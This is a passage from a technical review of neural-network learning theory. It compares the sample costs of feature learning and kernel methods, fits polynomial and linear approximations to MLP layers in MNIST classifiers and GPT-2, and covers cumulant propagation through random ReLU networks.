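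With n samples, the estimated gradient has a random error of length about √(d/n), spread over all d coordinates. This signal has length about 1/√d, so it is much larger than the error when n is well above d².

### Comparing the sample bound with a kernel

Up to logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on how evenly H covers the r directions, Damian and colleagues' bound is

n of order d²r + d·r^p,

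with a width of order r^p. A kernel needs on the order of d^p samples for the same class of polynomials. For d = 100, r = 1 and p = 4, the bound gives 10,000 + 100 = 10,100 samples, and d^p is 100 million. The second figure is generous to the network, because it ignores a factor of 1/4!. Counting independent polynomials gives the kernel a minimum of about 4.4 million samples, which still leaves the network a more than 400-fold advantage. Raising the degree to 8 leaves 10,100 unchanged, although the omitted factors grow, and increases d^p to 10^16.

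Learning starts to work at 10,100 samples. At that sample size, the two terms of the error bound that depend on n are each about 0.1 in mean absolute error, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a target with mean square 1. The term d·r^p arises because both stages use the same data. If the second stage uses fresh samples, the term falls to r^p.

Damian and colleagues tested the prediction at d = 10 on the target He_2(x_1)/2 + He_4(x_1)/(4√3), whose mean square is split equally between degrees 2 and 4. The random-feature and tangent models fitted the quadratic part, but their error stalled at 0.5 even with 1,000 neurons. With 100 neurons, the trained network's error fell from 1 to nearly zero without levelling off at 0.5. The network learned the direction from the quadratic part and then fitted a function of one variable.

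The learned weights also help with other targets that use the same directions. After the network was trained on at least about d² samples of this target, the number of new samples needed to refit its output weights to a pure cubic in x_1 did not depend on d. A kernel needs about d³ samples to learn the same cubic.

All this requires H to have rank r, so that every relevant direction appears in the target's average curvature. The pure polynomial He_4(v·x) violates this condition because its average second derivative is zero. Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound for such targets that suggests gradient descent needs at least d^(p/2) samples. This sample count is heuristic because the theorem allows adversarial errors in the gradient, whereas sampling errors are random.

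### The information exponent

The information exponent s of a single-index target g(v·x) is the lowest degree above 0 in the Hermite expansion of its link g. It is 1 for the ReLU and tanh, 2 for z² − 1, and 4 for He_4. The first-layer gradient of a neuron with weights w contains a signal along v proportional to (w·v)^(s−1). At the start of training w·v is about 1/√d, so each increase of 1 in s weakens the signal by a factor of √d.

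Gradient descent that uses each sample once, with squared loss, needs about d^(s−1) samples when s is at least 3. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a lower bound of d^(s/2) samples for all methods that use the labels only through averages of the label times a function of the input. For s = 4 and d = 100, that is a million samples compared with 10,000. Smoothing the loss surface closes this gap.

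The lower bound does not apply to methods that transform the labels. An example is y = He_4(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, where z = v·x. This label is uncorrelated with z² − 1, so a method that averages y times a quadratic learns nothing about v. But y exceeds 3 only when z² exceeds 6, which happens for about one input in 70, and z² − 1 averages more than 5 among those inputs. Replacing the label with an indicator of whether it exceeds 3 therefore gives a problem with information exponent 2.

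The generative exponent s* is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which the average of He_k(z) over inputs with the same label is nonzero for some range of labels. It is at most 2 for every polynomial link and equals 2 when the polynomial is even. It can be larger for other links, such as g(z) = z² exp(−z²), where it is 4.

Ordinary training can transform labels without anyone designing the transformation. If gradient descent uses the same sample twice, the weights depend on its label by the second step, so the second gradient contains the square of the label. Changing the loss function has a similar effect.

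### Near the theoretical limits

Chen, Wu and colleagues gave a gradient-based algorithm for two-layer networks that recovers v from about d^(s*/2) samples, or about d if d is larger, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for statistical-query methods, which use only noisy averages of functions of the input and label. For s* = 4, the best earlier guarantee for a gradient-trained network required about d³ samples. In simulations with the link z² exp(−z²), the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts. If v has only k nonzero coordinates, with k well below √d, about k^(s*) samples suffice. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and s* = 4, this reduces the number of samples from about 100 million to about 10,000.

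Targets that depend on several directions are harder to learn, because the network has to find all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of multi-index targets, which are polynomials of a fixed number of projections of the input. It needs only slightly more than d samples, where d is the input dimension, and its training time is only slightly above d², about the time it takes to read the data once.

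The improvement over d² comes from taking more than one step on the first layer. While the weights and the output are small, each step multiplies every weight vector by the same matrix,

(1/n) Σ t(y_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

where t(y_i) is the derivative of the loss at a prediction of zero. Repeated multiplication amplifies the hidden directions relative to the noise. After T steps the signal is about 1/√d times a factor that shrinks slowly with T, and the noise is about (d/n)^(T/2). If T is too large, however, all the weight vectors collapse onto the strongest hidden direction and the others disappear. Let R be the ratio of the largest to the smallest signal strength among the hidden directions. Up to a constant, the number of samples required is

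d log d · T² R^(2T) + d^(1+1/T) R².

With T = 1, the total scales as d², as in the one-step analysis. For R = 2, taking two steps instead of one reduces the total only from about 42,000 to 33,000 at d = 100, but from about 4 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^9 at d = 1,000,000. The T that minimizes the total grows roughly as √(log d).

The choice of loss determines which targets are learnable in this way. For the target He_4(x_1) + He_4(x_2), squared loss gives t(y) proportional to y, and the matrix contains no signal, just as H vanishes in the one-step analysis. The Huber loss grows only linearly for large errors, so it clips the large labels, which breaks the exact cancellation and makes the two directions detectable.

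Zhang and colleagues exclude targets in which some directions become visible only after the network has learned others, and they don't know whether their analysis extends to these staircase targets. When s* exceeds 2, the statistical-query bound is well above the number of samples needed in principle to determine v. For s* = 4 and d = 100, the bound is of order 10,000, while on the order of 100 samples are enough in principle. The guarantees also assume Gaussian inputs and modified training, in which one layer is trained at a time and the second uses fresh data. Zhang and colleagues cite a concurrent analysis of standard gradient descent with n proportional to d, but it shows only partial recovery of some directions.

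### Learning in directions that don't matter

Moving the first-layer weights can also increase the test error. Most of a weight vector's d coordinates lie outside the directions that the target depends on, and gradient descent changes those too. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, November 2026) shows how this increases the error in a two-layer network with an output factor of 1/N, trained on one fresh Gaussian sample at a time, with N and the number of steps proportional to d.

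At each step, every neuron's weights move along the same vector, the irrelevant part of the current input. How far a neuron moves depends on the prediction error, its output weight and the slope of its activation. Part of this movement depends on the target's projection of the input and follows a consistent pattern across neurons, which accumulates over many steps. The neurons' responses to irrelevant input start out nearly independent but become correlated, so averaging over neurons no longer cancels them. The prediction then fluctuates with parts of the input unrelated to the label.

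The correlation appears as isolated large eigenvalues, or spikes, in the N × N matrix of inner products between the irrelevant parts of the weight vectors. With d = N = 1,000, a tanh target and ReLU neurons, training raised the largest eigenvalue from about 4 to about 63. The spike held 5.5% of the total squared weight in the irrelevant directions, but it was 40% as large as the squared weight along the target's direction. The spike grew in proportion to d, so it is not limited to small networks.

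Demir and Doğan then compared four ways of training at d = N = 300. Random features had the highest final test error, followed by a single large first-layer step, and then by ordinary training of both layers. A variant that froze the irrelevant part of each weight vector in its starting direction and trained the rest had the lowest. A further reduced version, which also fixed the lengths of the irrelevant parts and tied the relevant parts to the output weights, matched the frozen variant with 301 trainable parameters instead of 90,300.

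The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spikes, because freezing also stops the irrelevant weights from growing in length. The theorems exclude the ReLU used in the simulations. The frozen variant also requires knowing the target's direction, so it is useful for diagnosis but isn't a practical training method. Demir and Doğan suggest low-rank updates to frozen random weights as a version that doesn't require this knowledge. They add that directions irrelevant to one task may matter for the next.

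### Are practical networks close to their kernels?

Image classification is the usual test. In 2019, Chizat and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare networks trained in the ordinary way, the same architectures in the lazy regime, and methods with fixed features, using results from other work for the last group.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained normally | 99.4% | 91.0% |
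| VGG-11, trained normally | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Linear model on random features | – | 84.2% |
| Linear model on hand-designed wavelet features | – | 82.3% |
| Tangent kernel of a purpose-built convolutional network | – | 77.4% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gap of 28 to 34 points between normal and lazy training overstates the difference between networks and kernels. The lazy networks failed to fit even their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem. The purpose-built kernel avoids this and trails the trained networks by 12 to 14 points. That comparison is also uneven, because the kernel result did not use data augmentation. The gap was about ten points in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment on clean images.

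In experiments by Geiger and colleagues, however, fully connected networks generalised better in the lazy regime than with feature learning on handwritten digits, handwritten letters, clothing images and CIFAR-10. The experiments used 10,000 training images sorted into two classes and varied α to move between the regimes. Feature learning gave better results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and for a fully connected network that received only the ten leading principal components of the digits. So a kernel can match or beat a trained network when the architecture gains little from learned features. The ranking may also depend on the amount of data. In the group's related work on a convolutional network and handwritten digits, the error fell as n^(−1/3) in the lazy regime and as n^(−1/2) with feature learning. A hundred times more data would reduce the first error about fivefold and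 the second tenfold.

Recent reviews mostly support scepticism about the kernel limit as a description of practical networks. Lavie, Levi and Kahn write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) that practical networks often operate far from this limit. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) cites several studies that found considerable deviations from infinite-width predictions, and computes finite-width corrections that extend the theory toward real networks. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), St-Arnaud disputes the usual conclusion that the hidden neurons' activations stay fixed in the infinitely wide lazy regime.

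If a network's starting kernel does not describe the trained network, its kernel at the end of training still may. Geiger and colleagues found that kernel regression with this final kernel generalised about as well as the network itself. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, found that the final kernel's leading eigenvectors lined up with the known learned features of two small models, one of which does modular addition. No one yet knows in general when the final kernel reproduces the trained function.

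### Truncating a network that has learned features

The sample size determines where to cut the expansion when the first layer is frozen, but not once training changes that layer. For example, Damian and colleagues' test target has half its variance at degree 2 and half at degree 4. At d = 100 with 100,000 samples, a kernel would learn only the quadratic half, so a quadratic truncation would reproduce the kernel's fit almost exactly. If the trained network learns the whole target, as the sample bound suggests, the same truncation misses half of the network's variance. A network that has learned He_4(x_1) + He_4(x_2) is a more extreme case, because its best approximation of degree 3 or lower is zero.

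Raising the cut-off for all inputs adds many coefficients, since a degree-4 polynomial in 100 variables has about 4.6 million. If the network depends only on v·x, nearly all of them are unnecessary, because the 100 coordinates of v and five polynomial coefficients describe it up to degree 4. With three directions, 300 coordinates and 35 coefficients are enough. A good expansion therefore has a high degree along the learned directions and a low degree, or none, along the others. Inputs with a few high-variance directions also need an uneven expansion, but their covariance gives the directions before training. Here the directions depend on the labels, so they have to come from the trained weights.

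Finding the target's directions can be harder than the one-step analysis suggests. In Demir and Doğan's example, the squared weight along the target's direction, summed over all neurons, is about 160, and the spike in the irrelevant directions reaches 63. Both are far above the random background, so a search for the first layer's dominant directions could return a spurious one along with the real one.

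Replacing the discarded terms with independent noise also fails, because the weight vectors are no longer nearly perpendicular. For two ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length 1, the parts above degree 1 are 22% correlated when the cosine between the vectors is 0.5, and 100% correlated when the vectors are identical. After a large step toward a single direction, most pairs of neurons have nearly parallel or nearly opposite weight vectors, so their discarded terms add up instead of averaging out.

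## Trained image and language models fitted by polynomials

Once training has changed the first layer, the data alone no longer determine a good polynomial approximation, but for a network with one hidden layer, it can be computed using the trained weights. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best fit and tests them on a handwritten-digit classifier, where a quadratic reproduces nearly all of the output. Similar attempts on the hidden layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, have mostly failed.

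### The best linear fit

The network is f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the rows of W₁ are the first-layer weight vectors, W₂ holds the output weights, and b₁ and b₂ are offsets. For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, the best linear fit under ordinary least squares has slope matrix Cov[f(x), x] Σ⁻¹.

For most input distributions this covariance has to come from samples. With Gaussian inputs it has an exact formula, because each neuron's input y_i = w_i·x + b_i is Gaussian too. Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts against the Gaussian density, gives

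Cov[σ(y_i), x_j] = Cov[y_i, x_j] · E[σ′(y_i)].

Collecting all neurons turns Cov[f(x), x] into W₂DW₁Σ, where D is a diagonal matrix of the average slopes E[σ′(y_i)]. The Σ cancels, and the best linear fit is

W₂DW₁x + a constant.

The fit therefore replaces each activation with a straight line with the activation's average slope. For a ReLU, the average slope is the probability that the neuron is active, so a neuron that is active on 30% of inputs becomes a line with slope 0.3. Belrose and Rigg also give exact formulas for the GELU, a smoothed ReLU that GPT-2 uses, and suggest numerical integration for other activations.

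### Quadratic fits

A quadratic in x is a linear function of the coordinates and their products x_k x_l. Treating the products as extra input variables turns the quadratic fit into ordinary least squares again, which now needs averages of the form E[σ(y) x_k x_l]. Belrose and Rigg reduce these to one-dimensional integrals by regressing each coordinate on y, so that x_k = α_k + β_k y + ε_k. Because all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the remainders ε_k are independent of y. Multiplying out and averaging gives

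E[σ(y) x_k x_l] = β_kβ_l E[σ(y)y²] + (α_kβ_l + α_lβ_k) E[σ(y)y] + (α_kα_l + Cov(ε_k, ε_l)) E[σ(y)].

(The paper misprints the last bracket as a product.) The same steps work for products of any number of coordinates, and so for any degree.

The quadratic fit is difficult because the least-squares problem is large. MNIST images have 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 products of two pixels. The covariance matrix of these products has about 95 billion entries, too many for the memory of a single large GPU. If the pixels were independent standard Gaussians, the matrix would be diagonal and the problem easy to solve. Belrose and Rigg used a more realistic model, a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit. They started from the standard Gaussian solution and finished the fit by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

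Their quadratic fits on MNIST are therefore numerical, and only the linear ones are in closed form. The problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. But if it stopped early, the quadratic would appear to fit worse than it can.

The mixture causes this difficulty. For a single Gaussian with any covariance, Hermite projection gives the quadratic part one neuron at a time, as

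½ E[σ″(y_i)] ((y_i − m_i)² − s_i²),

where m_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation of y_i. For a ReLU, E[σ″(y_i)] is the probability density of y_i at zero, so a neuron whose input rarely comes near the kink adds almost no curvature. Under a mixture, polynomials that are orthogonal for one component are not orthogonal for the others, and the coefficients have to be solved for together.

Polynomials of degree higher than 2 have too many coefficients to be practical for large models. A hidden layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 4.7 million parameters. A full quadratic for it has about 227 million coefficients, and a full cubic has about 58 billion. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the practical limit.

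*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) is an older method that handles deep networks, but the degree of its polynomial grows faster with depth. It replaces each activation with its Taylor polynomial around zero and combines the polynomials layer by layer. The degrees multiply, so three layers of cubics give degree 27. To keep the calculation manageable, the method constrains the network during training.

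### A digit classifier during training

Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST and saved copies of it during training. They fitted a linear function and a quadratic to each copy and measured the fraction of variance unexplained.

The errors of the linear and quadratic fits both fell during the first few hundred steps. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the linear fit's error began to rise sharply, and it kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit's error stayed roughly constant meanwhile, and at the end of training the quadratic still explained over 95% of the variance. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network first learned linear features and then largely quadratic ones. The early fall in error disappears if they compare predicted class probabilities instead of raw outputs.

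Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the network depends on the directions its linear fit uses. The fit maps 784 pixels to ten class scores, so it uses at most ten directions in pixel space. They ranked these directions by strength, removed them from the test images one after another, and ran the original network on the altered images. Its accuracy fell below 50% after they removed four directions and to about chance after all ten, although people could still read the digits. The accuracy of the linear and quadratic fits fell similarly. The network therefore relies heavily on these directions, even though its dependence on them is not purely linear.

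MNIST suits this method unusually well. A Gaussian mixture fitted to MNIST produces samples that people find hard to distinguish from real digits, so the Gaussian assumption introduces little error. The 95% figure was measured on samples from the mixture, so it does not cover any odd handwriting that the mixture fails to reproduce.

### GPT-2's feed-forward layers

GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers that each layer revises. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In GPT-2 Small, the feed-forward part has 768 inputs, 3,072 GELU neurons and 768 outputs, so it has the same form as the MNIST classifier.

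Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, computed the exact least-squares linear fit to each of the twelve feed-forward layers on Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of variance each fit explains on held-out text, with layers numbered from 0, and the corresponding scores for Pythia-160m, a model of the same size that also uses GELU.

| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160m |
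|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Layer 1 is nearly linear in GPT-2 but strongly nonlinear in Pythia-160m, and layer 8 is roughly the reverse, so the activation function does not determine which layers are nearly linear.

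Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, tested whether polynomials capture what the linear fit misses. The procedure subtracts the best linear fit from a layer's output, leaving the nonlinear part. It then compresses the layer's input to its top 50 principal components, which hold over 95% of the input variance, and compresses the nonlinear part similarly. Balogh used ridge regression to fit polynomials of degree 2 to 7 that predict the compressed nonlinear part from the compressed input, fitting on 70% of the tokens and testing on the other 30%. The reported scores are for the tenth of tokens with the largest nonlinear part.

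At layer 9, no polynomial explained more than 6% of the variance of the nonlinear part, and raising the degree made the fit worse, a sign of overfitting. The cubic's score stayed between 2.8% and 4.3% when the number of principal directions varied from 10 to 100 and the ridge penalty varied by a factor of 1,000. At layer 11, where the nonlinear part is larger on average, the best score was 26%. The paper's abstract gives 6% as the ceiling for highly nonlinear layers, but this is true only of layer 9.

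Balogh also clustered the layer 9 tokens in five ways and fitted a separate polynomial to each cluster. The best cluster reached 2.1%, and the average scores were negative, so the polynomials predicted worse than a constant. The only success was at layer 11, where a cubic explained 45% of the nonlinear part for paragraph breaks.

### How far the polynomial failure goes

These scores are weaker evidence against polynomials than they appear, because the paper does not specify whether the fits include products of different input directions. Without products, a degree-7 polynomial in 50 directions has only 350 terms and cannot represent interactions between directions. With all products, a quartic has 316,251 terms, more than the 100,000 tokens in the experiment, and a degree-7 polynomial has 264 million. Ridge regression with so few examples per term learns little beyond the low degrees, whatever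 the true function is. The 50 strongest input directions may also not be the ones the layer uses.

Whipp's test keeps the exact linear fit and adds a quadratic term of rank 16, made up of sixteen products of linear functions of the input. Across the 36 feed-forward layers of GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, the median gain was less than one percentage point of variance explained, and the largest was 13 points. The gain was unrelated to how nonlinear the layer was. A full quadratic in 768 variables has 295,296 products, so the result rules out a few dominant products but not a large number of small ones.

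Small neural networks did not do much better. Whipp also replaced layers with a narrower GELU network that had about a quarter of the original's weights. At layer 10 of GPT-2, this raised the variance explained only from 0.736 to 0.768. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the number of separate features in the layer, which is too large for any small replacement to capture.

Balogh's explanation is that the neurons act as on/off switches. In layer 11, seven neurons fire on most tokens. An eighth fires on 94.7% of the tokens for which all seven are silent and on 0.5% of those for which all seven are active. The layer's output is 2.8 times as large when all seven are silent as when all seven are active. Polynomials approximate switches poorly, but the layer 9 scores are lower than a single switch would produce. For a switch that flips at the middle of a Gaussian projection, a cubic explains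 29% of what the linear fit leaves unexplained, and a degree 7 polynomial explains 50%. The layer 9 scores of around 4% suggest many switches in different directions, switches that rarely flip, or too few examples to find the right directions.

### Replacing layers with linear maps

The linear fit can still be useful where it explains little of the variance. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted linear maps to the feed-forward layers of two larger GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, using 10,000 tokens per fit. Balogh then replaced one layer at a time with its map and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token prediction loss, so a perplexity of 30 corresponds to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

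| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +118% |
| Pythia-2.8B | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513% |

Balogh also trained a simple classifier for each layer that routes each token to either the linear map or the original layer. In the GPT-2 models, these classifiers sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. At four of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, perplexity fell slightly.

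Perplexity rises more when several layers are replaced together. Replacing twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised it by 246%. When Balogh replaced them one by one and briefly retrained the rest of the model after each replacement, the first five replacements did not raise perplexity. With four linear layers and much longer retraining on Wikipedia, perplexity on Wikipedia text ended 13.5% below the original model's, but the same retraining without any replacement lowered it by 14.8%. Only a version that mixed the linear maps with the original layers did better, lowering it by 17.3%.

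A low cost doesn't mean that a layer is nearly linear, because each layer adds its output to the token's existing representation. If the addition matters little, so does an error in it. In GPT-2 Small, deleting the output of the last feed-forward layer altogether raises perplexity by only 17%. The fair comparison is with that deletion, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, called loss recovered:

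loss recovered = 1 − (L_approx − L_full)/(L_zero − L_full).

Here L_full is the loss of the intact model, L_approx is the loss with the approximation in place, and L_zero is the loss with the layer's output set to zero. For the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a replacement that raised perplexity by 3% would recover about 81% of the loss reduction that the layer provides.

### Why digits and GPT-2 gave different results

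Part of the contrast comes from how the scores are defined. The 95% on MNIST is a share of the total output variance, whereas the 6% at layer 9 is a share of the variance that a linear fit leaves unexplained, measured on the most nonlinear tokens. If a linear fit explains 90% of the variance and a polynomial explains 6% of the rest, the total is 90.6%. As a share of total variance, the measure used for MNIST, a linear fit alone reaches 99.6% at layer 2 of GPT-2.

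In layers 5 to 9, however, the linear fit explains at most 40%, and the restricted polynomials explain only a little more. The MNIST fit used every product of two pixels, but neither GPT-2 study tried the equivalent fit, which would need 227 million coefficients. The digit network's task is also much simpler, since it produces ten class scores, while a GPT-2 layer produces 768 outputs that have to work for every kind of text.

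Whipp found that the input variance at layer 1 of GPT-2 is about 30 million times as large in the strongest direction as in the weakest, and that one output coordinate has about 100 times the median variance. If such inputs are far from Gaussian, the closed-form formulas give the wrong average slopes. In that case, Belrose and Rigg recommend starting from their polynomial and refining it on samples of the real inputs.

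*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reports that transformers lose little performance when they are trained from the start with purely quadratic feed-forward layers. Each layer can double the degree, so the feed-forward parts of a twelve-layer model can together reach degree 4,096. Ordinary training of a GELU model, however, does not push each layer towards a quadratic.

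### Rare inputs behind a good average

Variance explained is based on the average squared error, so a large error on rare inputs may barely change it. If a network's output shifts by three standard deviations on one input in 1,000, an approximation that misses only this shift leaves just 0.9% of the variance unexplained. A test on 500 random inputs has a 61% chance of including none of the inputs where the shift occurs.

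The linear replacements in GPT-2 Medium show this kind of skew. At layer 12, Balogh measured how much the linear map raised the loss on each token. The median increase was a negligible 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45, which multiplies the probability of the correct next token by 0.64. The worst 5% of tokens therefore add at least 0.0225 to the average loss. Replacing a layer in this part of the model raises perplexity by about 1.6% to 2.5%, which corresponds to an average loss increase of 0.016 to 0.025. The worst 5% thus account for roughly the whole net increase, and the increases and decreases on the other tokens nearly cancel.

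Token identity does not predict where these errors occur. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear layer in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still needed it, and for 40 the linear map did better than the original layer. Average perplexity and variance explained both hide these errors, so a list of percentiles or worst cases is more informative than either.

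Averaging over output coordinates is misleading in another way, because coordinates with a large variance dominate the total. Whipp therefore also computed the variance explained for each of the 768 coordinates and took the median. The table shows this median for four layers, together with the change in perplexity when the linear fit replaces the layer.

| Layer | Variance explained, total | Variance explained, median coordinate | Increase in perplexity |
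|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |

In layer 1 of GPT-2, a single output direction accounts for nearly all of the total variance, and a typical coordinate is far from linear. Replacing the layer with a linear fit still raises perplexity only slightly, because that direction matters most to later layers. In llama-160m, a linear fit that explains more of the total variance nearly triples the perplexity. Adding a rank-16 quadratic term cuts the perplexity increase from 76 to 43, although it raises the variance explained by only 0.002. Small errors in an early layer can grow as later layers process them.

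Within a single layer, the size of the error can be a better guide to its effect on the loss. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied the errors that sparse autoencoders make when they approximate a model's activations with a few features at a time. It split these errors into a part that is linear in the activations and a nonlinear part, and found that the nonlinear part affected the loss in proportion to its size. The split also shows whether a better linear fit could remove some of the error.

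The fitting method can distort the scores too. On layer 1 of GPT-2, a linear map trained by gradient descent explained only about 25% of the variance after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution explained 95%. Without the exact solution, Whipp could have mistaken a nearly linear layer for a strongly nonlinear one. The choice of text mattered less. On *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, the linear scores changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, though one layer's score changed by about 0.20.

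Polynomials are also less reliable on rare inputs, because they grow without limit as the inputs grow. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (Sehanobish, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates activations with ratios of low-degree polynomials, which can include bounded terms like 1/(1 + t²). But the paper's error guarantee covers only a fixed interval of neuron inputs, so an evaluation needs to report the range of those inputs along with the average error.

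## Deep networks with random weights

In a deep network, each activation acts on the previous layer's output, so truncation errors in early layers affect all the later ones. The May 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues follows truncation through many layers to estimate the average output of one random network, given its weights, over Gaussian inputs. This average is one number per output neuron, the constant term of the network's Hermite expansion in its inputs. Estimating it is a more modest task than reproducing the network, since it doesn't determine the output at any particular input.

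The networks have L hidden layers of N ReLU neurons, with N inputs, N outputs and no offsets. Each weight is an independent Gaussian draw with variance 2/N, which keeps the typical size of the signal the same in every layer. The weights are drawn once and averages are then taken over inputs, whereas the kernel formulas for infinitely wide networks fix the inputs and average over weights.

In a given network, the average input to a neuron varies across the second hidden layer with a standard deviation of about 0.80. Each neuron's input fluctuates around its own average with a standard deviation of about 1.17. The estimator has to work out these averages from the weights.

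The standard approach is sampling: run m random inputs through the network and average the outputs. The mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by m. Wu and colleagues divide every method's error by that variance, so sampling has a normalised error of exactly 1/m, and any other method's error can be converted to the number of samples that would give the same error.

### Cumulants

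Their method, cumulant propagation, replaces the samples with a summary of how the neurons' values are distributed. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced it in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. Cumulants are a family of averages that extends the mean and the covariance to more variables. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of two variables is their covariance. If a, b, c and e are four variables with their means subtracted, the next two orders are

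κ(a, b, c) = E[abc],

κ(a, b, c, e) = E[abce] − E[ab]E[ce] − E[ac]E[be] − E[ae]E[bc].

The average of a product of random variables is a sum over all ways of splitting the factors into groups, where each split contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. Cumulants of order 3 or higher are zero for jointly Gaussian variables, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

In a wide random network, the higher-order cumulants of the neurons' inputs are small. Each input is a sum of N activations with random weights, so it is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. A cumulant of order r typically has size N^(−(r−1)/2), but it is larger by a factor of √N if every neuron in it appears an even number of times. At N = 256, a variance is of order 1, the covariance of two different neurons is of order 1/16, and a third-order cumulant is of order 1/256.

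### From one layer to the next

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a maximum order K (here an integer, not a kernel). It starts from the Gaussian input, which has zero mean, identity covariance and zero higher cumulants. It then alternates between two steps until it reaches the output, and returns the output's means.

The first step passes the cumulants through a weight matrix W. Cumulants are linear in each of their variables, so for the covariance of two neurons' inputs Z_i and Z_j the rule is

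Cov[Z_i, Z_j] = Σ_a Σ_b W_ia W_jb Cov[X_a, X_b],

where X_a and X_b are activations in the previous layer. Order r works the same way, with r weights in each product. This step adds no error of its own. It is expensive, though, because a table of order-r cumulants has N^r entries and multiplying it by the weights takes on the order of N^(r+1) operations.

The second step passes the cumulants through the activation σ, and this is where truncation comes in. Each neuron gets its own Hermite expansion, taken around a Gaussian with that neuron's mean and variance. Let h_k be the k-th coefficient, scaled so that it equals the average k-th derivative of σ under that Gaussian. For the ReLU, h_1 is the probability that the neuron is active. If the inputs Z_i and Z_j are exactly Gaussian, then

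Cov[σ(Z_i), σ(Z_j)] = Σ_{k≥1} h_k(i) h_k(j) Cov[Z_i, Z_j]^k / k!,

which is the power series of the kernel again, now for neurons with nonzero means. Higher cumulants add further terms. The mean of a neuron's activation, for instance, becomes

E[σ(Z)] = h_0 + h_3 κ_3/3! + h_4 κ_4/4! + …,

where κ_3 and κ_4 are the neuron's own third and fourth cumulants. Wu and colleagues list all such terms with diagrams that show which neurons each cumulant connects, and they keep the terms that are large enough to matter at the chosen order.

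A Taylor series around zero would not work here because a neuron's mean and variance don't shrink as the network widens, so infinitely many terms have the same order of magnitude. The Hermite coefficients sum these terms exactly, and the remaining terms contain only small cumulants.

With K = 2, the algorithm first applies the weights of each layer to the means and the covariance matrix. For each neuron, it then computes the Gaussian average of the ReLU, the average of its square, and the probability that the neuron is active. The two averages give the new means and variances. The new covariance of two different neurons is their covariance before the ReLU times both probabilities, which is the k = 1 term of the series. These probabilities are also the slopes that replace the ReLU in Belrose and Rigg's linear fit to a trained network. With K = 1, the algorithm keeps only the means and one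 average variance for the whole layer.

### Repeated neurons

As with the kernel matrix, truncating the covariance series works for off-diagonal entries, which pair two different neurons, but not for diagonal entries. In the first hidden layer, the k = 2 term of an off-diagonal entry is typically about 2% of the k = 1 term at width 256 and about 1% at width 1,024.

On the diagonal, the k = 1 term gives a ReLU activation in that layer a variance of 0.50 instead of the true 0.68, a shortfall of 27% at every width. The next layer then receives inputs with too little variance, so the average output of a ReLU whose input has mean zero is 14% too low. The same problem affects every higher-order cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once.

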